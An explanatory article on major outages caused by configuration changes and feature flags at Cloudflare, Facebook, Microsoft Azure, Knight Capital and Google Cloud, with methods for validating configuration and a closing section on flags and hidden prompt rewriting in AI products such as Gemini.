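Suppose a ticket seller uses the bot detector to stop bots from buying up concert tickets. If the detector fails stale, it uses a list of traits that is a few minutes or hours old and may miss the newest bots. If it fails open, both bots and people can buy tickets, and if it fails closed, nobody can. Cloudflare's new policy is for the detector to fail stale if possible and otherwise to fail open.

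A login check that fails open would let in anyone who asked, which is worse than locking employees out. Cloudflare sells a service called Access that decides who may enter a company's internal systems. During the November outage, most people who tried to log in through Access got an error page and could not reach the system behind it. Because failing open would be dangerous for some products, Cloudflare reviewed each critical product separately. In December it said that some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed.

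Failing stale often does the least harm because traffic keeps flowing and the check stays in place. In May 2026, DENIC, the registry for German `.de` domains, published faulty security signatures that made millions of domains unreachable. Cloudflare says its public service for looking up internet addresses reduced the impact by continuing to give out older answers.

All three options depend on the program detecting a fault. The proxy can reject a file with 201 features because it exceeds a limit. But a file with 60 features that make ordinary customers look like bots would pass the same check, and the proxy would replace a good file with a bad one. The older proxy failed in a similar way in November, when it gave every visitor a score of zero and customers' blocking rules treated that score as genuine. Cloudflare would have to monitor the staged rollout for a sudden rise in blocked visitors,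 as well as for crashes, to catch faults like these.

### February 20, 2026: an accident during the repairs

Some organizations own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, and have Cloudflare announce to other networks that traffic for those addresses should come to it. If Cloudflare withdraws the announcement, other networks have no route for that traffic. Employees removed prefixes by hand when customers asked. Cloudflare considered this risky and, as part of Code Orange, wrote a program to do it automatically.

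*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reproduces the faulty line. The program was supposed to fetch the prefixes awaiting deletion from Cloudflare's address system, but its request, `/v1/prefixes?pending_delete`, gave `pending_delete` no value. The address system applied that filter only when it had a value, as in `pending_delete=true`, so it returned every customer prefix. The program then began deleting them all.

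Between 17:56 and 18:46 UTC it withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 prefixes before an engineer stopped it. At that rate, it would have withdrawn the rest in about two and a half hours. Some customers may not have known whom to call, because the addresses appear from outside to belong to the customer rather than to Cloudflare, as the network monitoring company ThousandEyes points out.

Customers could restore many prefixes themselves through Cloudflare's website. For about 300 others, the program had also deleted the settings that connected the addresses to Cloudflare's services, and engineers had to resend those settings to every server. They finished at 23:03. By Cloudflare's timeline, the outage lasted five hours and seven minutes, although its report also gives a figure an hour longer.

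This fault began in code that had been reviewed and tested. The reviewers and testers had concentrated on the steps a customer would follow to remove a prefix. They did not test what would happen if the program ran by itself, and the data in the test environment was not realistic enough to expose the mistake. Cloudflare merged the code on February 5 and released it on February 20, ten minutes before the damage began.

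Releasing the program in stages would have given little protection, because a single copy could change data that the whole network relied on, and the address system passed each change to the network immediately. Cloudflare was working on staged releases for address changes but had not finished.

The outage therefore supports the case for completing Code Orange, but it also shows that the repairs carried risks. As software engineer Lorin Hochstein points out in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026), Cloudflare was automating a dangerous manual task to make it safer, and a bug in the automation caused the outage. An employee removing prefixes by hand can also make mistakes, but would probably have noticed long before the thousandth deletion.

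Checking each deletion separately might not have helped, because removing one prefix is an ordinary request and the warning sign was the number of deletions. Cloudflare planned a circuit breaker, which automatically stops changes that happen too fast or too widely. The program was withdrawing about 22 prefixes a minute, so a limit of 100 an hour would have stopped it in under five minutes. Cloudflare also planned to define the format of requests to remove prefixes more strictly, and to release copies of the address data in stages so that it could quickly return to an earlier copy.

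When Cloudflare announced the end of Code Orange, it said the work would have prevented the November and December outages. It did not make the same claim about February.

### Later incidents, to December 2026

Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026), a review of the year's outages published in mid-November, names the February 20 outage as Cloudflare's major one of 2026. The smaller incidents after May mostly affected one region or the tools customers use to change their settings. A hardware failure in Dallas caused errors for 20 minutes on June 6. Exame's *A internet caiu?* (2026) reports trouble with the customer dashboard on June 12, and outages.live's *Cloudflare* (2026) records a similar fault on November 26. Cloudflare kept delivering stored web pages both times. On December 3, outages.live listed slow connections in Dallas and Amsterdam but gave no cause.

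Cloudflare has gone seven months without another worldwide outage, which is an encouraging but short test. It earlier went more than six years, from July 2019 to November 2025, without an outage that stopped most of its core traffic, even though it was sending configuration to every server in seconds throughout.

One fault after the program ended did involve configuration. Browsers trust a website's security certificate only if it comes with a valid chain of other certificates. From May 31, Cloudflare sent some websites' certificates with a chain in an unsupported format. It fixed the problem on June 3, but according to Tech Times, the same kind of fault returned on June 5 and took Cloudflare about ten hours to fix. Error-page counts may miss a fault like this because the browser ends the connection before requesting a page.

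## Facebook, October 2021: a failed command check, and how configuration can be validated

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare sent faulty changes by routes that lacked important checks. Facebook in October 2021 and Microsoft in October 2025 checked the changes that took their services down, but the checks failed. The Facebook and Microsoft outages are better evidence of what a check has to examine and how long it has to wait before passing a change.

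### A maintenance command disconnects Facebook

Facebook connects its data centers through a private network called the backbone, which has tens of thousands of miles of fiber-optic cable. When someone opens the app, its request for data goes to a small facility nearby, which forwards it over the backbone to a large data center. Engineers often take part of the backbone offline to repair a cable, add capacity or update a router (a machine that directs network traffic).

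Facebook (2021) traces the outage of October 4 to a maintenance job. A command meant to assess the capacity of the company's global backbone network disconnected the entire network. Facebook had an audit tool that was supposed to stop such commands, but a bug let this one through.

In a shorter post the day before, Facebook (2021) had blamed a faulty configuration change. The two accounts are compatible because, as Richard (2022) explains in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, the maintenance commands changed the configuration of the backbone routers. Draining a router means moving traffic off it so that engineers can work on it, which is harmless as long as other routers can take over.

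When Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool, Facebook said it had nothing to add to its post, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tool misread the command, had no rule against it, or identified it as dangerous but failed to block it.

Losing the backbone caused a second failure, which involved two systems that the whole internet uses. One is the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name such as facebook.com into the numerical address of a server. It gets the answer from name servers that the website's owner runs.

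Networks use BGP, the Border Gateway Protocol, to announce which addresses they can deliver traffic to. Cloudflare's faulty program cut off customers in February 2026 by withdrawing such announcements.

Facebook's name servers were in the small facilities. Each one withdrew its BGP announcement if it could not reach the data centers, because that usually meant its own connection was bad. This is sensible when one facility has a problem, since visitors can use another. On October 4 every facility lost its connection at once, so all the name servers withdrew their announcements and became unreachable, although they were still running.

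Martinho and Strickx, in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, describe how this looked from Cloudflare's network. They saw a burst of routing changes from Facebook at about 15:40 UTC, and by about 15:50 DNS lookups for facebook.com were failing. WhatsApp and Instagram became unreachable too. Apps kept retrying and people kept reloading, so DNS services around the world received 30 times as many queries as usual. Lookups for facebook.com began working again at about 21:20.

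The repair took hours because the outage had also disabled the tools needed to fix it. Engineers could not reach the data centers over the normal network or the separate emergency one, and many internal tools did not work without DNS. Facebook sent people to the buildings, where strict security slowed them down. The routers were tamper-resistant, so their settings were hard to change even with physical access. Facebook still accepts slower recovery in exchange for better everyday security, since it hopes that outages like this are rare.

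Engineers also had to restore services carefully. Power use at individual data centers had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden rise in demand could have damaged electrical systems or overloaded the caches, which hold copies of frequently used data. Facebook had practiced for this in drills that take a whole data center or region offline, but it had never simulated the loss of the backbone.

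The audit tool is the only safeguard that Facebook's posts describe between the command and the routers. If the command could have changed only one region at a time, with a pause to confirm that the region was still reachable, the damage would probably have been limited to one region. The audit tool also needed testing, because a tool that rarely has to block anything can stop working without anyone noticing. One way to test it is to run a dangerous command in a simulated network and check whether the tool blocks it.

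### Azure Front Door: a rollout that finished before the fault appeared

The fault that caused Microsoft's outage on October 29, 2025 got past a more elaborate set of checks. Azure Front Door carries web traffic for Microsoft's own products and hundreds of thousands of customers through more than 200 groups of servers around the world, called edge sites. When a customer changes a setting, a part of the system called the control plane translates the change into a form the edge servers can read. The servers then load it and apply it to traffic.

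Boltrics, which lost service that day, reproduces Microsoft's review in its *Microsoft Root Cause Analysis*. Customers made a series of valid changes while two versions of the control plane were in use, and that sequence produced data that the edge servers could not handle. Microsoft's tests missed the problem because they did not cover every feature across different versions.

Front Door released customer changes in stages, and each stage had to report that its servers were healthy before the next began. The system waited about a minute between stages. Microsoft's times show why that was too short:

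| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:35 | Customer change produces the faulty data |
| 15:36 | Preproduction servers load it and remain healthy |
| 15:39 | Most edge sites have it |
| 15:41 | Preproduction servers start to crash |
| 15:43 | The protection system blocks all further changes |
| 15:45 | The crashes have reached edge sites worldwide |

The rollout reached most of the network in four minutes, and the fault took five minutes to appear. Waiting six minutes after the first stage would have confined the crashes to preproduction.

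Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, explain the delay. When a server loads a new configuration, requests already in progress continue to use the old one, and the server frees the old version's memory later. The bug was in the code that tracks whether anything still needs that memory. Servers reported success after loading the new configuration but before cleaning up the old one, so their reports were accurate but came too early to reveal the fault.

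According to the final review, the faulty data went through the validations and passed. Microsoft's early statement, quoted by The Stack, had said instead that a defect let the deployment "bypass safety validations".

Engineers had actually bypassed the protection system less than three weeks earlier. On October 7 another bug produced incompatible data, which the system blocked. On October 9 engineers cleaned up the stuck data by hand in a way that bypassed the system, and the data spread to some edge sites and crashed them. Tiwari and colleagues put the effect on availability at about 6% in Europe and 16% in Africa. Microsoft now requires cleanup work to go through the same stages as any other change.

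The premature success reports also spoiled the rollback. Front Door keeps a snapshot of the last configuration known to work and can return to it automatically, but the snapshot included the faulty data because that data had apparently succeeded everywhere. Cloudflare's policy of keeping the last good file has the same weakness.

Microsoft removed the faulty entries from the latest snapshot by hand instead of using an older one. It began sending out the corrected version at 17:40, but service did not fully recover until 00:05, more than eight hours after the first crashes. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that another defect had made servers discard their saved copies of customers' configurations. Rebuilding the copies took about 4.5 hours, while a restart with them intact would have taken about one hour.

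Servers now finish the cleanup before they report success, and Microsoft says this reveals any such fault within ten seconds at each stage. Microsoft also added stages and lengthened the waits. A change that used to spread worldwide in 5 to 10 minutes took about 45 minutes in December 2025 and about 20 by March 2026. As a result, customers also have to wait longer to remove an outdated page or block an attacker.

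Front Door's security data already moved much more slowly. Microsoft updates its attack signatures and lists of suspicious addresses daily, with waits of more than 12 hours during the rollout. So at least one large network operator does not consider it necessary to send all its security data everywhere in seconds.

### Five checks on one file

Facebook's audit tool judged a command before it ran, while Microsoft's system watched servers that had already loaded the change. Between these extremes there are several other ways to check configuration. Suppose the online shop's checkout page asks a courier company for a delivery price, and reads these settings:

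```
timeout_seconds: 5
retries: 2
page_limit_seconds: 20
backup_rates: rates.csv
```

The page waits five seconds for the courier's answer and, if none comes, tries twice more. It must finish within 20 seconds. If the courier never answers, the page takes a price from the backup file. Each of these edits contains a mistake that the checks above it in the table would miss:

| Check | Edit it catches | Why the edit is wrong |
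|---|---|---|
| Syntax | `timeout_seconds 5` | The colon is missing |
| Types and schema | `timeout_seconds: five` | The program needs a number |
| Rules relating several values | `timeout_seconds: 8` | Three attempts take 24 seconds, and the page has 20 |
| Running the program's own code | `retries: 0` | The program divides by the number of retries |
| Canary | `timeout_seconds: 1` | The real courier takes 1.5 seconds to answer |

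A syntax check only establishes that a program can read the file. It is worth having because it takes almost no effort and a text editor can run it while someone types. It would not have prevented any of the outages described so far, because the programs could read the files.

A type is the kind of value a setting takes, such as a whole number or text. A schema lists the settings a file may contain, with their types and usually their permitted ranges. The shop's schema might allow a timeout of 1 to 30 seconds and up to five retries. It would also reject a misspelled setting such as `retrys: 3`, which many programs would silently ignore, so the engineer would think the change had worked. A schema can also limit the length of a list. A limit of 200 entries, applied before release, would have stopped Cloudflare's oversized bot file.

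A schema helps only if it describes the program correctly. CrowdStrike's validator approved Channel File 291 because it expected 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. Companies can reduce this risk by generating both the schema and the code that reads the configuration from a single definition, so nobody has to keep two descriptions consistent.

Rules relating several values catch combinations in which each value is acceptable alone but not together. The shop's rule is (retries + 1) × timeout ≤ page limit. The original file passes, since 3 × 5 is 15, but a timeout of 8 gives 24 and fails. Someone has to know the settings are connected and write the rule, so this check tends to cover combinations that have already caused trouble.

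Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes a failure caused by a missing rule. Azure Resource Manager, the system through which customers create and change cloud services, used a secret key to read its own access policies. Staff were supposed to switch to another key before replacing this one by hand. But when they registered it with Microsoft's key management system in February 2025, they left automatic replacement on.

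Ten months later, on December 8, the system replaced the key while Resource Manager was still using it. Azure customers in China had trouble managing their services for about nine hours. Azure's separate cloud for the US government had the same setting and its own timer. It failed later that day, before engineers had finished the first repair.

The missing rule is that if staff replace a key by hand, automatic replacement must be off. A schema would accept either setting. This rule is harder to enforce than the shop's because the check needs both the setting in one system and information about how another system uses the key. Microsoft planned a more general protection that would block the replacement of any key a program is still using.

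### Running the program on the new values

Setting `retries: 0` exposes a bug in the program. Zero is a reasonable choice for a shop that wants no second attempts, and it passes the schema and the timing rule. But the program calculates the pause between attempts by dividing the spare time by the number of retries. With the original file, the pause is (20 − 15) / 2, or 2.5 seconds. With no retries, the calculation becomes 15 / 0, and the program stops. A check that reads only the file can't find this bug unless the check's author already knows about it.

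Running the program will find the bug only if the test reaches the faulty line. Any test order will reach it if the program calculates the pause before every request. But if the program calculates the pause only after the courier has failed to answer, a test in which the courier answers will miss the bug.

The shop probably has tests for this code already, but they are likely to use their own values, such as two retries, so they will keep passing whatever the real file contains. Engineers can instead make the tests read the configuration they are about to release. Some tests will then fail even when nothing is wrong. For example, a test that checks for exactly three attempts should fail if the shop deliberately chooses four. Engineers can safely reuse tests that should pass with any sensible file, such as one that checks that every shopper sees a price.

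Some settings matter only in an emergency. If an engineer misspells the name of the backup file, `rates.csv`, the shop works normally until the courier's system goes down, perhaps months later, and then shoppers see no price. *Early detection of configuration errors to reduce failure damage* (Xu et al., 2016) argues for finding configuration errors early. The program can easily check for this one by opening the backup file when it starts and looking up one price, using the same code it would use in an emergency.

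Microsoft has built this kind of check into every Front Door server. A separate process called the Food Taster, which carries no customer traffic, loads each new configuration first. The main program loads the configuration only if the Food Taster loads it without crashing. In a drill in January 2026, engineers deliberately sent out a faulty configuration. Tiwari and colleagues report that the Food Taster crashed as intended, the update stopped within about five seconds and customers noticed nothing. Facebook's audit tool would have benefited from a similar drill.

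Because the Food Taster handles no requests, it may miss a bug that appears only while requests are in progress. Microsoft therefore also changed the processes that carry traffic so that they keep running with their old configuration if the process that manages them crashes.

### What a canary adds, and what it can miss

With `timeout_seconds: 1`, every calculation in the shop's program still works. The tests pass because the test version of the courier responds instantly. The real courier takes 1.5 seconds, so the page times out every time and shows a backup price. If the shop sends the change to 5% of shoppers first, nearly all of them will see backup prices, while hardly anyone else will. To catch the problem, the shop has to measure how often backup prices appear, because the page neither crashes nor shows an error.

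A small canary can still hide a problem with load. Suppose the shop sets four retries and a timeout of three seconds. This passes the timing rule, since five attempts of three seconds each take 15 seconds. On a day when the courier's system is failing, each shopper with the change sends it five requests instead of three, which is 67% more traffic. With the change on 5% of shoppers, total traffic rises by only about 3%, which nobody is likely to notice. The extra traffic grows as the rollout widens, so the later stages need watching as closely as the first.

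Microsoft had a failure of this kind in December 2025, in a service that grants employees temporary administrator rights. Engineers began gradually releasing a database configuration change on December 15, and all measurements stayed healthy as it passed through several groups of users. On the evening of Friday, December 19, the change reached a group with a much heavier workload. Customers began to see errors on Monday morning, and the quiet weekend may have hidden the problem until then.

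The change made each request require more processing. The service had overload protection, but it counted requests, and their number was normal. The engineers did not connect the errors with a change that had reached those servers more than two days earlier. They reversed it anyway, about eight and a half hours after the trouble began, and the errors stopped. Microsoft said it would build a tool to help engineers match late failures with earlier configuration changes. Without such a tool, a fault that takes days to appear can get through a staged rollout even when the company measures the right things.

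### Valid values and old bugs

Companies that review and validate their changes seldom have failures caused by simple typos. More often, a valid new value exposes an existing bug in the program or breaks an unwritten requirement. The Front Door outage and Cloudflare's December 2025 outage both happened because a valid value exposed an existing bug. Better schemas can do little about such bugs, because they would have to reject values that customers are entitled to choose.

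Configuration changes have accounted for 16% of service-level incidents at Facebook, a substantial share but a minority, even though the company had already invested heavily in managing them. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* called configuration errors a major source of site outages in 2015, six years before the backbone failed. Surfing Complexity's *Why do config changes keep coming up in major incidents?* (2021) warns that engineers may remember the outage reports that mention configuration and forget the rest. The same objection applies to the cases in these sections, which are famous failures and provide little evidence of how often configuration changes go wrong.

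Testing every valid configuration of a large system is impossible. Even the shop's file allows 30 timeouts and six retry counts, and if the page limit can be anything from 1 to 60 seconds, that makes 10,800 combinations, not counting the backup file. Front Door has hundreds of thousands of customers, each with many settings. Its October 29 fault also depended on the order of the changes and on which version of the control plane had processed each one, so a test that loaded only the final settings into a fresh copy of the system could have passed.

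Microsoft responded by testing changes across different versions and by fuzzing the data that the control plane sends to the edge servers. Fuzzing can produce combinations that no engineer would think to test, but it samples only a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

A configuration change can cause a failure even when the file and the program are both correct. On February 2, 2026, Microsoft accidentally applied a policy that blocks public access to a group of its own storage accounts. The policy suits private data, but these accounts held software that customers' virtual machines needed to download, so attempts to create or enlarge groups of machines began to fail in several regions. To catch the mistake before release, a check would have needed information about what the accounts were for.

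## Knight Capital in 2012 and Google Cloud in 2025: feature flags that did harm and one that was missing

Feature flags are among the simplest kinds of configuration, since most hold only yes or no. But changing one can switch a running program from one whole section of code to another. In August 2012 a flag started trading software that Knight Capital had stopped using nine years earlier, and the company lost more than $460 million. Google had the opposite problem in June 2025, when a bad piece of data caused worldwide crashes in code it had released two weeks earlier without a flag.

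### How a flag works

Suppose the online shop has written a new way to calculate shipping costs. The engineers keep both versions in the program and let a flag choose between them:

```
if flag_is_on("new_shipping", customer):
    price = new_price(order)
else:
    price = old_price(order)
```

The program looks up the flag each time it runs these lines. A rule stored outside the program determines whether the flag is on, such as "on for employees, on for 5% of customers, off for everyone else". To pick the 5%, the shop can take the last two digits of each customer's number and turn the flag on for 00 to 04, so a customer gets the same version on every visit. The shop can raise the share to 50% with a few keystrokes.

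*Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) sorts flags by purpose. Release flags hide unfinished work and let a company turn a feature on gradually. Experiment flags split customers into groups, so the shop can see whether the new prices lead to more completed orders. Permission flags give a feature only to certain people, such as subscribers. Operations flags let staff shut off part of a system in an emergency. A release flag is no longer needed once every customer has the feature, but the shop needs a permission flag for as long as it has subscribers.

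### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight was a US stockbroker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated its loss, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the trouble to 2003.

Knight's order router, SMARS, took in a customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges to fill it. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, counted the shares as they traded and stopped when the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counting to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was filled.

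In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, which was due to open on August 1. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Starting on July 27, Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. No colleague checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

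| | Flag not set | Flag set to "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Seven servers with the new code | Ordinary routing | New program for small investors |
| One server with the old code | Ordinary routing | Power Peg, with no working count |

Installing the code in stages gave Knight little protection. Until the exchange's program opened, customers presumably had no reason to send orders that needed the flag, so the server still running the old code seemed to work as well as the others.

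On the morning of August 1, an internal system sent Knight employees 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The first went out at about 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and employees generally did not read them.

In about 45 minutes of trading, Power Peg turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders to the exchanges, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned in the other 74. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

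The attempted rollback made things worse. Knight removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, but orders kept arriving with the flag set. In the old code that flag activated Power Peg, so those servers began running it too.

An automatic limit could have reduced the loss whatever the cause. Knight did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. The unexplained trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop any trading. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, so anyone watching it had to know them already. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

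The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented Knight's $460 million loss. Using a new flag might also have prevented it. The eighth server, which the installation missed, still ran old code that would have had no instruction for a new flag, so it would probably have just handled some orders badly. Instead, Knight reused a flag for which the old code still had an instruction.

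### Google Cloud, June 12, 2025

When a customer's program sends a request to Google Cloud, a system called Service Control checks that the customer has permission and has not used up its quota, the amount of use Google allows. On May 29, 2025, Google added a new kind of quota check. According to Google's incident report, which Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) reproduces, the code went out region by region, but the faulty part did not run during that rollout because only a change in quota policy would trigger it.

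At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, an automated update added a quota policy with blank fields, which Google's systems copied to every region within seconds. In each region, the new code tried to use a value that did not exist. It had no error handling for that case, so it crashed, and it crashed again each time it restarted. Dozens of products returned errors, including Gmail, Google Drive and Google Meet.

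Google's engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes. The new code had an off switch, which Google calls a red button, and the engineers had applied it everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In Iowa, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read from, and recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Service Control did not make each copy wait a random and increasing time before trying again, which would have spread the load. The outage also took down Google's status page, so the first public notice came about an hour late.

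Google says a feature flag would have let it enable the check gradually, starting with its own projects, and catch the fault before customers were affected. That would have worked only if Google had turned the flag on in a test region that already had a policy like the faulty one. If Google had turned it on region by region in early June, before any policy triggered the new code, every stage would have looked healthy, and the blank fields would still have crashed every region on June 12. Code that could handle a blank field would have prevented the crash whether the flag or the policy came first.

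The red button was an operations flag, but Google released the code with the new check already on, so the button shortened the outage without limiting how far it spread. Google has since promised to put every change to its critical programs behind a flag that is off by default. It also promised to let requests through if a check fails, and to copy data to its regions in steps, even where the business wants it everywhere at once.

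Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, asks whether the resulting differences in data between regions will cause a later outage. For example, just after a customer buys a larger quota, Google might accept the customer's requests in Belgium but refuse them in Iowa.

A flag had caused an outage at Google three weeks earlier. Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025) describes a configuration change on May 19 that mistakenly turned off a flag controlling how virtual machines reported their state to other systems. Safety checks meant to spread such changes slowly did not start, and the change went out quickly. Spot machines, which Google can take back from customers when it needs the capacity, got stuck while shutting down. The backlog slowed the creation of other machines in two US regions,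 and the disruption lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes.

### Why changing a flag is a release

At Knight and in Google's June outage, the dangerous code was already on the servers and ran only when a flag or a policy triggered it. A company can put new code through review, tests and a staged rollout with its flag off, but the rollout then mostly tests whether the program works without the feature. The feature is really released when somebody turns on the flag, which may take one click on a web page.

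So it matters who can change the flags. *An Extended Model of Software Configuration* (2022), which reviews earlier research, reports that companies commonly manage flags through a dedicated system. Giving marketing or support staff access to such a system makes sense for experiments and subscriptions, but the same page may also list the flag that controls how the shop takes payments. Unless the system sets separate permissions for these flags, an employee who isn't allowed to release code alone can change how payments work.

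Recording each flag change also matters. When something breaks, engineers first look for a recent release, and they will find nothing if flag changes leave no record. On May 19, Google's monitoring alerted engineers 45 minutes after the trouble began, but they started the rollback more than six hours after the alert. The rollback took 26 minutes. Google's report does not explain the delay, but an engineer in that position would want a list of recent flag changes.

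Testing every combination of feature flags is impractical, as it is for other settings. Each flag doubles the number of possible states, so twenty independent flags give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, and many large programs have hundreds.

Most flags do not affect each other, so engineers can do well with far fewer tests. Eight carefully chosen tests can cover every combination of settings for every pair of the 20 flags, though they can miss a fault that depends on three. Engineers can also look for the flags that interact. Schröder, Kevic and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Feature Flag Interdependencies in Microsoft Office*, inferred these interactions from the program's logs and proposed using them to choose tests. Both methods would have missed Knight's fault if engineers had tested only the new code, because the fault required both the flag and an old version of the program.

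### Old flags and the cost of removing them

Few companies leave a flag in place for nine years, but many add flags faster than they remove them. *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) examines the change history of two large open-source products: Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, and GitLab, which teams use to build and release software.

| | Kubernetes | GitLab |
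|---|---|---|
| Period | 8 years 7 months | 5 years 1 month |
| Flags added | 603 | 3,442 |
| Flags removed | 448 | 3,038 |
| Active in August 2025 | 155 | 403 |
| Median time before removal | 734 days | 185 days |
| Active flags older than any flag ever removed | 8 | 25 |

The Kubernetes totals overstate the turnover, because engineers reformatted or re-sorted the list three times and many moved lines counted as both removals and additions. GitLab releases a new version every month and Kubernetes about every quarter, which explains much of the difference in lifespan. Tërnava calculates that a typical flag in either product lasts about six releases.

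In 12 Python projects that Hoyos and colleagues studied, developers removed 75% of flags within 49 weeks. Evidence that old flags cause faults is weaker. *How the adoption of feature toggles correlates with branch merges and defects* (2020) found more defects in open-source projects after they adopted flags, and suggests poor control of old flags as a possible reason. But projects may adopt flags because they are growing and changing faster, which could also produce more defects.

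*Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash has more than 56,000 feature flags and creates about 2,300 a month. DoorDash calls a flag stale if nobody has changed it for 90 days and code still refers to it, unless staff have retired or exempted it. In May 2026 it had 1,659 stale flags. The company estimates that removing one by hand takes an hour or two, so removing them all would take at least 1,659 hours.

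Removing a flag can also change what the program does, because the code usually contains a default for each flag and the live value may differ. If the default in the shop's code is "off" but the flag has been on for every customer for a year, an engineer who relies on that default will delete the new shipping calculation and keep the old one.

DoorDash built a system of AI agents to remove feature flags from its code. The system looks up a flag's live value, asks an engineer to confirm it, and then edits the code. In an evaluation on 50 flags, engineers accepted 31 of the removals without changes and 14 after small corrections. The other five needed substantial work because the agents had left some dead code behind. Chandratre and Datar saw no new bugs, and the average cost was $4.79 per flag. They were evaluating their own company's system, though, and the sample was small.

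### Controls on flags

A flag system can require a second person to approve each change, a safeguard that Knight's installation lacked. Emergencies need an exception, because an engineer should not have to wait for approval to stop a program like Power Peg from buying shares. A company might therefore let one engineer turn a feature off but require two to turn it on. But switching something off can also trigger an outage, as happened at Google in May 2025 and at Cloudflare in December 2025.

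Turning a flag on or off in stages limits the damage either change can do, but only if the flag system enforces the stages, which Google's did not in May 2025. The system should refuse any change that skips a stage, except through a separate, well-guarded route for emergencies.

Engineers tend to neglect to test a flag's off position once the feature is in general use, while they keep changing the code around the old version, as Knight did in 2005. New data can also make it impossible to return to the old version. Suppose the shop's new calculation lets customers choose a delivery hour, which the old one cannot read. Turning the flag off would then break every order that includes an hour. A test could catch this by placing such an order with the flag on, turning the flag off and opening the order again.

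The same test matters even when nobody changes the flag. If the program cannot reach the flag system, it typically uses the default in its code, so a network fault could return every customer to a version that nobody has run for a year.

Expiry dates can stop release flags from lasting that long. Kubernetes developers write the planned removal into the flag's definition, for example a note that a feature finished in version 1.33 should lose its flag in 1.36. DoorDash searches daily for stale flags and assigns each one to the person who created it. Some developers remove an old flag for each one they add. Developers can ignore an expiry date, so a company could make the program's build fail once a flag has expired. It should also never reuse an old flag's name while any server might still have the old code.

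### Flags in AI products

A company that runs a chatbot can use the same few lines of code to choose a system prompt. If a flag called `short_answers` is on for 5% of users, the program adds "Answer in at most three sentences" to the chatbot's instructions for those users. Other flags can select the model or set the score at which a safety classifier blocks a question. One user may get the new prompt with the old model while another gets the new prompt and the new model. This makes complaints hard to interpret, as happened with Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code in 2026, when overlapping changes reached different users.

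On February 27, 2026, Google changed a setting of this kind in the safety filter that serves all its Gemini models. The change enabled a path in the filter's code, as a flag does, although Google Cloud (2026) does not call it a flag or mention a trial group. Certain requests then overloaded the filter. For almost two hours, many business customers in the United States and on Google's global service got errors from Gemini instead of unfiltered answers, so the service evidently failed closed. Google reversed the change and promised mandatory validation checkpoints in its rollouts.

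Automatic monitoring noticed the errors within 17 minutes, but it might have missed a change that made the filter block harmless questions.

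## Gemini, February 2024: a hidden layer that rewrote image requests

Google's chatbot Gemini kept running when it failed in February 2024, unlike the programs in the outages described so far, which crashed or stopped responding. Users who requested pictures of German soldiers from 1943 or medieval British kings got pictures of people of several races. Reporters concluded that Gemini was adding words to users' requests before passing them to the image model. Google confirmed that it had adjusted Gemini to show a range of people, but its public explanation did not mention rewriting requests.

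### From request to picture

An image model draws a picture from a written description. People often type only a few words, so companies have a language model write a fuller description first. When Baum and Villasenor (2024, *Rendering misrepresentation*) typed "generate a banana" into OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3, the language model wrote a paragraph about a ripe, unpeeled banana with a glossy skin on a white background.

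The same steps can change who appears in a picture:

1. The user types "a group of rich people".
2. The language model reads this together with the company's instructions. It writes a new description of a "diverse group of elegantly dressed people" in front of a mansion, with diamond necklaces, a fountain and a setting sun.
3. The image model draws the new description.
4. The user gets a picture that includes people of different ethnic backgrounds, without having mentioned ethnicity.

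Slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures made from this request showed any such range. When Baum and Villasenor typed only "rich people", the rewritten text did not mention diversity, and the pictures showed little of it. An engineer who had read the instructions would probably not have predicted that leaving out "a group of" would have this effect.

A company can also use a template, a rule that adds fixed words such as "of diverse backgrounds" to any request that mentions a person. This takes little computation, but a simple template adds the same words whether the request is for a firefighter or a pharaoh. Outsiders can sometimes expose a template with an unfinished request such as "a person holding a sign that says". If the template adds its words at the end, they may appear on the sign.

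Companies rewrite requests for other reasons too. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) gives the example of a request for the basketball player LeBron James as a jockey. The rewritten request was for "a professional basketball player", because OpenAI wanted to avoid pictures of public figures.

### Why companies add diversity

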